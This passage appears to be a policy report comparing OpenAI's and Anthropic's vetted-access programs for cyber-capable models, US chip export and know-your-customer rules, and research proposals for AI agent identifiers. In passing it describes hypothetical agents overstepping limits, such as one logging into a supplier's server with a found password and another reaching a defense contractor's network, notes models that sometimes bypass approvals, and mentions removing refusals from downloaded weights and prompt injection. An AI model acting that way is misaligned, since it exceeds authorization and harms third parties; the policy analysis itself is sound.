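OpenAI restricts some biological capabilities too. The security company NeuralTrust describes trust-based programs that reserve the most sensitive capabilities in security and biology for vetted users, and monitors that screen conversations about either field. Daybreak approval does not extend to biology, because it reduces refusals only for security work and leaves OpenAI's other safeguards in place. Daybreak's rules also don't specify what a biologist would have to prove. A verified passport or company registration could be useful evidence in both fields. But permission to test a network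 doesn't show that a laboratory can handle a dangerous pathogen safely, so OpenAI would need to assess the biological work and its risks separately.

### OpenAI as judge of its own customers

Through Daybreak, OpenAI decides who gets trusted access for security work, although it wrote in April that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and more automation over time. Later that month, OpenAI argued in its action plan against restricting access to a limited group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

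Parts of Blue meet that standard. Anyone can find out which hardware keys qualify, and the identity check works the same way for everyone. The criteria for Red leave more to OpenAI's judgment, since reasonable people could disagree about whether a firm would "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". OpenAI also sells its own security tools, so it may have to decide on applications from competitors. Its published rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

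More objective criteria would not fully solve this. A passport check is easy to apply consistently, but it shows almost nothing about what someone plans to do with the model. Evidence about a firm's work and clients is more informative, but somebody has to interpret it. An outside reviewer could reduce the conflict of interest but would still have to interpret that evidence.

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) objects that restricted access leaves out the maintainers of open-source software. He accepts that restricting access is a practical response to a dual-use model and gives large companies a head start. But those companies depend on the maintainers' software, and the maintainers don't have corporate security budgets. They must deal with the flaws that automated tools discover, and they will still be exposed when equally capable models become widely available.

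OpenAI agrees that the head start is temporary. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen defenses before advanced attack capabilities spread. The company wants to equip defenders widely during this window. It has committed $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States, and aims for them to use it within six months. Operators of essential services such as water systems have priority. By April, OpenAI's open-source program had given more than 1,000 projects free security scanning.

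People outside Daybreak also benefit when members report what they find. An early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Its maker, Mozilla, rated them high severity and has shipped fixes for many of them. Mozilla has staff to do that work, but a volunteer who receives a similar batch of reports has to fix the flaws without the strongest tools, because individuals cannot apply for Red.

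## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: three levels and the proof each demands

Anthropic chose who could use its strongest model before it let security firms apply for access. On April 7, 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that access was limited because the model had, within a few weeks, found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and worked out how to exploit many of them without human help. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic wanted its partners to fix what they could before other models had similar abilities, and offered them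 up to $100 million in usage credits.

Six months later Anthropic opened applications for access to models of this class. It now publishes a list of the evidence it accepts from each kind of applicant, which is more specific than OpenAI's criteria for Daybreak Red.

### One model under two names

In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. At the time, it said it knew of no developer, itself included, with safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model's hacking abilities. On June 9 it judged its new safeguards ready and released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members.

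Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that look for potential misuse. When they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Trusted customers got Mythos 5, which was the same model with the safeguards on security work lifted, whereas OpenAI trains separate models for some of its Red customers.

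The arrangement depends on the filters working. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that Anthropic moved quickly, having considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier.

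Trusted status now adds less than it did in June, because the public version can do some of the same work. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, is allowed to look for vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the security filters should interrupt users of its coding tool about 60 percent less often per session. Requests to do penetration testing or scan compiled programs still go to an Opus model.

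### Unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

If press reports are right, the restrictions on Mythos Preview failed on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group that communicated through a private Discord channel reached the model that day. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was by combining that person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor.

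Bloomberg reported in April that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

The group never applied for anything and got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, so stricter vetting of customers such as Apple or Microsoft would not have prevented this.

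### The three levels

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a smaller program for security professionals who used its Opus and Sonnet models. It had a single level, which relaxed the filters for dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that some activities, such as writing ransomware, stayed off-limits to everyone. Anthropic replaced that level with three and added Mythos to all of them in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, published on October 6, 2026.

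Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
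| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic says everyday work, such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws, needs no approval. Most operators of power grids or water systems need only Defense Access, because they are protecting their systems rather than attacking them.

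At every level, Anthropic still bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last ban doesn't cover people who hide their intent. Anthropic also warns that its filters may still block permitted work.

Higher levels require more security controls. A Defense Access organization must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password, and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. A Red Team Access organization must use phishing-resistant authentication and attest to company-domain accounts, devices it controls, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

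From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant authentication and ban long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a credential that soon expires. The short lifetime limits the damage if a credential is stolen. Criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks against a French retail chain and other targets. A seven-day limit would have cut them off sooner, and a credential that expires within hours would have been of little use to them.

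An organization's administrators decide which employees get access. At the two higher levels, they may add only people from the team named in the application, and every administrator counts toward the user limit. If a company that uses the API exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. On Team plans, though, Defense Access applies to every user, including employees who do no security work.

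### The US government's part in Specialized Access

An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it has permission to test critical systems and describe the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic then works with the US government to review every application in depth. Anthropic's help pages don't explain what the government checks, or who has the final say if the two disagree.

Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access without requiring reapproval for current models, so many of the level's first members got in through an earlier invitation. This was convenient for companies already making urgent repairs, but it means that members at the same level may have supplied different proof.

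The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists reasons why it might turn an organization down at any level. Several have little to do with the applicant's conduct. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organization to hand over access, which depends partly on the law where it operates. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A firm with a spotless record could fail on either ground. (Government limits on foreign customers raise related questions.)

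### A small testing firm applies for Red Team Access

A penetration-testing firm that has six employees, is eighteen months old, and has no accreditation might want Claude to help it break into clients' networks with their permission.

The firm has to apply from a Claude Enterprise or API account, and an administrator of that account submits the application. Anthropic then runs its usual business and identity checks on the firm and the administrator.

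Next the firm must show that testing really is its business. A better-known firm can do this with one item in its own name. An accreditation such as CREST is enough, and so is full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. So is a recent credit for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or a listing as an organization that may assign CVE numbers. The small firm has none of these, so Anthropic asks it for all of the following:

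- proof that it registered as a business a year or more ago
- a public description of the testing it offers
- two or more testers who hold certificates in offensive security
- one document about a real job from the past year, with confidential details removed (a statement of work, a test report or a reference from a client)

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register or on the certificate issuer's website. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An applicant firm can use its own website to describe its services.

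The firm only has to attest to its security controls at this stage, although Anthropic enforces some of them later. A workspace in Anthropic's API console stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, which for Red Team Access include turning off API keys entirely. Anthropic can't confirm through these settings that the firm ran background checks on its testers.

If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that level, perhaps within two days of applying, while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. It can then analyze malware and confirm suspected flaws. The decision on Red Team Access should take two weeks, but high demand is slowing reviews. If Anthropic denies Red Team Access, the firm keeps Defense Access and can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

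The first approval covers only work on the firm's own code and systems, so the firm needs a second approval to work for clients. Most testing firms would apply to offer a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and review everything the client receives. The client never gives the model instructions or sees its raw output. The firm has to explain how the service runs, name a security contact and a company officer who signs off, confirm six security commitments, and accept an extra set of contract terms. This takes about another week, and the firm must repeat it for each service. If the firm starts serving clients before getting this second approval, Anthropic can remove it from the program.

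Approval is harder to get for companies that sell software built on the model. Anthropic accepts applications only for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers, so a firm that wants clients to type their own requests can't yet apply.

### What the evidence covers

The firm's evidence falls into five kinds, which leave different things open:

| What Anthropic gets | Kind of evidence | What it leaves open |
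|---|---|---|
| Registration number and the administrator's ID | Identity | What the firm intends to do |
| Two testers' certifications | Credentials | Whether those testers will supervise the work |
| A recent contract, test report or client reference | Track record | Whether the testers stayed within the agreed boundaries |
| Public description of services, statements about security controls | Self-attestation | Whether they are true |
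| Requests and answers from the firm's use of Claude | Monitoring | What the firm does outside Claude |

The first four come before approval and the last comes after it. The year-old registration is also partly a track record, but a weak one, because a company can exist for a year without doing anything. The requirement mainly makes a shell company slower to set up.

The certifications are probably the hardest part to fake, since two real people must have passed examinations and Anthropic can check with the issuer. The client document is weaker evidence than it looks, because a statement of work shows that somebody hired the firm but not how the job went. Redaction protects the client, but it may also remove the name Anthropic would need to confirm the engagement.

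Past conduct matters more when a large company applies for its own testing team. The company can submit a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines whether its controls worked over a period. It can also point to a bug bounty program that has paid outside researchers for at least 12 months. Either is better evidence than a promise, because the company had to maintain its controls or program while outsiders could observe it. The company must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance.

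All of this proof concerns the conduct of people and firms. Suppose the small firm's testers have never accessed a system without a client's permission. They connect Claude to scanning tools, write its instructions and leave it running overnight. The agent finds a password that also opens a supplier's server, and it logs in. Anthropic couldn't have judged how likely that was from the firm's certificates or client references, and it doesn't ask the firm to test the agent before using it.

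Anthropic tests the model itself and found Mythos 5.1 less likely than Mythos 5 to ignore explicit constraints in pursuit of a user's goals, though it acknowledges that the model can still sometimes bypass approvals. These results don't vary with the tools and instructions each customer adds.

### Why Anthropic keeps the data

Only monitoring provides evidence of what an agent does. Every request the overnight agent sends to Claude passes through Anthropic, which by default retains data from its Mythos models for 30 days. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the program, with exceptions for some customers, so that it can watch for misuse and find malicious members.

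A filter that judges each request alone can miss an attack spread over many requests. Scanning a network, testing a password and copying a file may all belong to an authorized test, so someone has to look at the sequence to notice if the target changed halfway through. Anthropic says it retains data to catch such attacks, spot new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms. It promises to log every time a person looks at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

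*Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the program as an exchange in which specialists accept closer surveillance to get models without filters. Some bans and blocks remain, so the models are not entirely unfiltered, but specialists do give up some confidentiality for fewer restrictions. Anthropic keeps a copy of their requests for a month, and a testing firm's requests may describe unrepaired holes in a client's network.

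Organizations exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the program without retention for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring will continue, but by default the customer's own staff will do any human review. This should work well against a stolen login or a rogue employee, but less well if the customer itself were misusing the models.

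Anthropic uses what it sees of members' activity mainly to restrict access. It may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its published lists don't count a year of use without violations toward a higher level. Customs agencies do promote traders partly on their observed conduct, and Anthropic has a much more detailed record of its members than any customs officer has of traders.

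### Biology

Approval for security work leaves the biology safeguards in place at every level. Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives researchers Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research and keeps the others, including those on hacking. It developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Biology and security raise a similar dual-use problem. In Anthropic's testing, its models had no training for the task but outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. That skill could help treat a disease or design a dangerous virus.

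### Do credentials favor established firms?

Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these companies now also compete on access to models, which gives AI companies influence over which security firms succeed. If Anthropic awards access based on accreditations and memberships, it will tend to favor firms that are already ahead.

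The evidence lists partly support this. An accredited firm sends one link, while the small firm has to assemble four items. A firm in its first year with none of the accepted proofs has to wait, however skilled its staff. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, so an independent researcher who writes exploits for a living is worse off than a junior employee of an accredited firm.

But one of the accepted proofs, a recent CVE credit in the firm's own name, is open to almost anyone skilled enough to find a vulnerability, and outsiders can check it. A firm with this credit needs neither the year-old registration nor the second certified tester. On paper, a freelancer who sets up a company could qualify this way, although Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval to applicants who meet a listed requirement. Defense Access could help them earn the credit, since it covers confirming that a suspected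 flaw is real.

Looser rules would be easier to abuse. If a new company needed only a website to qualify, the operators who used shell companies and thousands of false accounts to copy Claude could easily get access. It is hard to rely on track records without putting newcomers at some disadvantage, since they don't have one. Anthropic could reduce that disadvantage by, for example, letting individuals apply for Red Team Access with several CVE credits and two named references, and limiting each approval to one person.

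The objection is much weaker for defensive work. An open-source maintainer can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID and a description of the work, and should hear back in two days. Once approved, the maintainer gets the same Mythos models as a bank's security team, with tighter filters. OpenAI's most permissive models, by contrast, are closed to individuals.

Anthropic also offers some help without vetting recipients for direct access. It reasons that the greatest risk comes from people who can steer a model themselves, and that a finished patch or security alert is much safer to share. Its scanning product, Claude Security, has run on Mythos for companies with Enterprise plans since August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software. In October,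 Anthropic (2026) added free regular scans for open-source projects and on-site engineers for defenders of critical infrastructure. It conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced the overall risk enough, although partners had found many vulnerabilities.

Cost may be a bigger obstacle than paperwork for small defenders. An approved maintainer on the Pro plan still has to buy usage credits to run Mythos. The current version starts at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word).

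## Know-your-customer rules in law for computing power and models

OpenAI and Anthropic check their customers voluntarily, against their own standards. Proposals to make such checks compulsory in AI borrow heavily from banking, where the law already requires them. Governments have aimed know-your-customer rules mostly at AI chips and the data centers that rent them out, and much less at models.

### What a bank has to do

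Suppose a trading company wants to open an account at an American bank. The bank first collects the company's name, address and tax number and confirms that they are genuine. Under the 2016 Customer Due Diligence Rule, from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), it must then verify the identity of the company's "beneficial owners", which means everyone who owns at least a quarter of the company and one person who controls it.

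Next the bank assesses the customer's risk. A bakery with two local owners needs less scrutiny than a firm that moves money among five countries for clients it won't name. The bank then monitors the account, compares its activity with the business the customer described, and reports suspicious transactions to FinCEN without telling the customer.

WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November 17 FinCEN proposal that would no longer require banks to collect the same ownership information each time an existing company customer opens another account. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status where other risk factors warrant it. WilmerHale warns that Congress or a later administration may scrutinize banks' reasons for asking. Nationality matters much more in the AI rules.

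### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed similar duties for American cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, make sure foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on a 2021 executive order about hackers who rent American servers, and the training reports were based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

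Egan and Heim, cited in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), wanted the government to require cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks because, like banks, they control a point that customers have to pass through. The idea suits large training runs, where one identifiable customer rents many chips for a long time.

The proposal would also have let Commerce exempt a provider from the identity checks if the provider ran an adequate program to detect and deter abuse of its servers. The exemption would have benefited the provider rather than its customers, but it would have depended on the provider monitoring what customers do.

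President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports, and no final rule appears to have followed. That left a gap in export law. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had not counted cloud computing as an export, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer in Shanghai could therefore remotely use a restricted chip in a Malaysian data center, even though a supplier needed a license to ship the same chip to Shanghai.

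### The November 2026 rule on data centers

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that gap on November 19. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

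A data center's owner or operator may need the license if the data center takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get the license or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because it considers them less of a threat to national security.

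Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

$$\text{TPP} = 989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800, \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}.$$

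That is a low threshold for training. 760 H200s running for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed would perform about $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and Biden's order required reports above $10^{26}$.

But the threshold applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. The rule as written seems to let a Chinese company rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators without a license. Training one large model across such sites would be slow and awkward, but running many copies of a finished model would be easy.

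To know whether it needs a license, an operator has to investigate more than the customer named on the contract. BIS expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Data centers that serve companies from those countries must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

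According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), BIS interprets "knowledge" so that red flags in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and exporters may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. For example, an exporter should ask questions if a new company with no products orders 2,000 chips.

The two American measures carried over different parts of the banking procedure:

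| Step in banking | 2024 cloud proposal | November 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Foreign customers | Data center customers and their end users |
| Find the real owner | Beneficial owners | Headquarters, ultimate parent, ownership or control |
| Assess the risk | Provider's own procedures | Country, computing power, type of use |
| Monitor | Large training runs | Changes of use that cross the threshold |
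| Report | Foreign customers' training runs | License application |

Banks report transactions that look suspicious, whereas a data center's supplier needs a license because of where a customer's parent company is located, even if the customer uses the chips to design better batteries.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has also restricted access to particular models by nationality. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access to them for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that the order covered its own foreign employees and that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to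 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic still turned both models off for everyone to make sure it complied. The shutdown was temporary, and Mythos was back in use by August.

Anthropic's existing identity checks would have done little to separate Americans from foreigners. Anthropic had checked only some users, a US driver's license doesn't prove citizenship, and verifying a business doesn't establish its employees' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

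Such controls would be a crude way to sort users by risk. Under the June order, a Canadian engineer who repairs critical software at an American company would have lost access, while an American criminal could have kept it. Nationality matters more if the concern is foreign intelligence services, but they can also use stolen or borrowed American accounts.

### Checks by model providers

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or an identity card number.

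American bills have been narrower. California's SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who rented enough power to train a frontier model, and ask about their business purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The GUARD Act, which US senators introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot providers to verify users' ages in order to protect minors. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler, which has passed the House, would extend export controls to remote access, chiefly to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through the cloud. None of these would make a model provider find out who a customer is and what the customer intends before selling access to a capable model. (Bills to register AI agents take a different approach.)

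One reason may be practical. Ansari notes that checks on training apply to large customers who commit to long jobs, while a company that serves a finished model receives huge numbers of small requests, many from software. The company could check each customer once, when the account opens, and link later requests to that account. Banks also check customers when they open an account, but they have to monitor the account afterwards. For a model provider, monitoring means examining people's prompts, which intrudes on their privacy more than recording how many chips they rented.

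### What the rules reward

The June order sorted people by nationality, while the November rule sorts companies by headquarters and ownership, then by scale and, for recommender systems, by end use. A company's past behavior does not change its category. BIS could consider a good record in a case-by-case review, but the company would still need a license.

The rule's second part also relies on nationality. It requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. A careful Malaysian operator that filed the same reports would still need a license.

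An earlier rule made KYC checks a condition of more lenient export license review. Since January 2026, suppliers shipping chips such as the H200 from the United States to China have been able to get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include KYC safeguards, remote-access safeguards, and third-party testing in the United States. But the same chip going to the same customer in China still faces a presumption of denial if it is shipped from a third country, according to Federal Register (2026).

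In export law, the closest thing to a trust tier is "validated end user" status. A company's record of compliance counts toward approval, and an approved company can receive controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the status to data centers. Avellar and Grunewald note that, in return, these data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

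That arrangement offers operators lighter checks in exchange for a good record, much as customs agencies do. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have made it part of a worldwide system of tiers. Some operators would have had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, among other conditions, according to the regulations reproduced on CustomsMobile. The government never enforced the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November. Even under that system, an operator's status would have depended largely on where its chips were and who could use them. An agent running on those chips could have leaked its users' data without affecting the operator's status.

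### Shell companies and intermediaries

A buyer that can't get chips under its own name can use another company's, most easily a subsidiary's. Quartz (2026) reports on whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to buy advanced chips there. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) clarified that the license requirement, which had existed since 2023, depends on a buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent, wherever the buyer is.

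This covers subsidiaries that are openly Chinese-owned, but an intermediary may have no Chinese parent. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month, according to ABC News.

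The November rule covers indirect access, so it can apply to an intermediary whose owners are all Singaporean. The supplier has to know, or have reason to suspect, whom the intermediary serves. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend enhanced KYC checks, where exporters use specialized software to search corporate filings for links to restricted companies. They rate these checks as moderately effective and acknowledge that the checks work only before a sale. They give a low rating to cross-checking a customer's stated use against its line of business.

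Buyers can also resell chips. Nvidia and server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does unless they knew of its plans. The reseller is liable, but the US government may struggle to get the reseller's records from abroad.

Physical inspections help, but people can deceive inspectors too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

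Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if determined smugglers can still get through. They propose adding independent auditors, because BIS lacks the staff and technology to inspect widely, and auditing how much computing power cloud providers supply to each customer. Their argument is fairly strong for chips, because housing, powering and cooling thousands of them leaves traces. Accounts with a model provider are much easier to multiply, as shown by the Chinese companies that copied Claude through thousands of false accounts.

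### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware, without a provider that could check their identity or suspend their account. One verified customer could also give copies to many unverified people. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, which Ansari identifies as a way to defeat safeguards inside the model.

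Customer checks can still catch people who rent hardware, but running a model takes far less hardware than training one. DeepSeek's R1, a large downloadable model from January 2025, fits on one server with eight H200s, which has a TPP of about 127,000. A Chinese company could run more than 90 such servers in a foreign data center before reaching the November threshold, above which its supplier would need a license. Many smaller models run on an ordinary computer, so their users don't need to rent hardware.

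Checks on hosted models may also push users toward downloadable ones, since both criminals and people with honest reasons for avoiding an ID check can switch. This argument against checks is weaker while hosted models are more capable than downloadable ones, because a refused customer still loses access to the better models.

Ansari finds that controls outside a model can still work after a user has removed the ones inside it. An agent built on a downloaded model still has to log in to a shop or pay through a bank, and the shop or bank can require credentials first.

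## Research proposals for agent identifiers

A shop or bank that wants credentials from an agent first has to tell that agent apart from others. Many organizations can't do this even with their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9 percent treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys. If three agents share a key and one places a bad order, no one can tell from the key which agent placed it.

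Researchers have proposed agent identifiers, which are labels, usually backed by a cryptographic key, that distinguish one agent from others and can link it to information or to a principal. The proposals differ on what the label should identify, and that choice determines how long a certificate attached to it stays valid.

### An identifier for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular plane and leads to its maintenance and incident records. It defines an instance as a user plus a history of interaction, which is roughly one chat session, so two people using the same model at the same time have separate instances. If one instance has read a web page containing malicious instructions, the other is unaffected, and a bank might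 want to deal with only the unaffected one.

The identifier would have two parts, one shared by every instance of the system and one unique to each instance. It would come with attributes, meaning any information that might help someone decide how to treat the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a system card documenting the system and its tests, a database of incidents involving the system, and the identifiers of any instances that this one came from or created.

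The last attribute would help if, for example, an agent created dozens of sub-agents through several AI companies to make scam calls. The telephone company would record each caller's identifier, and investigators could follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Police could perhaps trace them through internet addresses too, but more slowly.

The company that runs the system would issue the identifiers, since it can usually see when a user starts a new session. The user, the services the agent contacts and other agents could read them, and auditors or regulators might get access later. The issuer could hide some attributes from some readers. For instance, a bank might learn that an agent's instructions contain no jailbreak without seeing the instructions.

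A reader can rely on an identifier only if nobody altered it in transit, it came from the named issuer, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the issuer is trustworthy. Encryption and digital signatures can meet the first two conditions, and existing standards for attaching signed statements to content could help with the third. The paper sets the fourth aside as a social question. Even an honest issuer can supply outdated information. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

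*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a more detailed "agent card" that includes the agent's goals, its tools, and the people and companies behind it. The card would include more information for riskier activities, so an agent trading stocks would disclose more than one looking up train times.

### What certification could add

In their 2025 paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues treat the identifier as a container for an identity binding, which links the agent to a legal person, and a set of certificates. The certificates might state which tools the agent can use, how capable it is after its user's modifications, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation.

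Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. An operator can produce a list of an agent's tools, but measuring the agent's capability after modification would probably require examining its activity log, and doing that without exposing the user's data is an open problem. Certifying that an agent has never dealt with a particular other agent might be possible but would be invasive. Auditing the AI company instead of the agent avoids some of this work but misses any changes users make afterwards.

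The paper also leaves open the question of when to revoke a certificate. It notes that claims about an agent's future behavior may become outdated as the agent continues to run.

The 2024 paper on identifiers describes one kind of certificate more concretely. Before a user shares sensitive information with another person's agent, a trusted third party could check that agent's entire interaction history for prompt injections and, if it finds none, add a certificate to the agent's identifier. But the third party would have to read everything the other person has told the agent, and the next message the agent receives could contain an injection. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could instead run behavioral tests on the live agent and link the results to its identifier.

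### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine a homeowner who asks Claude to speed up an internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on an OpenAI model, and brings in small, cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defense contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude instance that approved the connection.

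Thin identity would tie each of those actions to a human principal. It resembles know-your-customer checks in banking, and it is enough when some human could have prevented the harm. Thick identity would identify the AI itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so the law could penalize it directly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib consider this necessary because people use agents to avoid supervising every decision. If a Walmart employee commits a murder that no manager could have foreseen, fining only Walmart would do little to deter the next murder.

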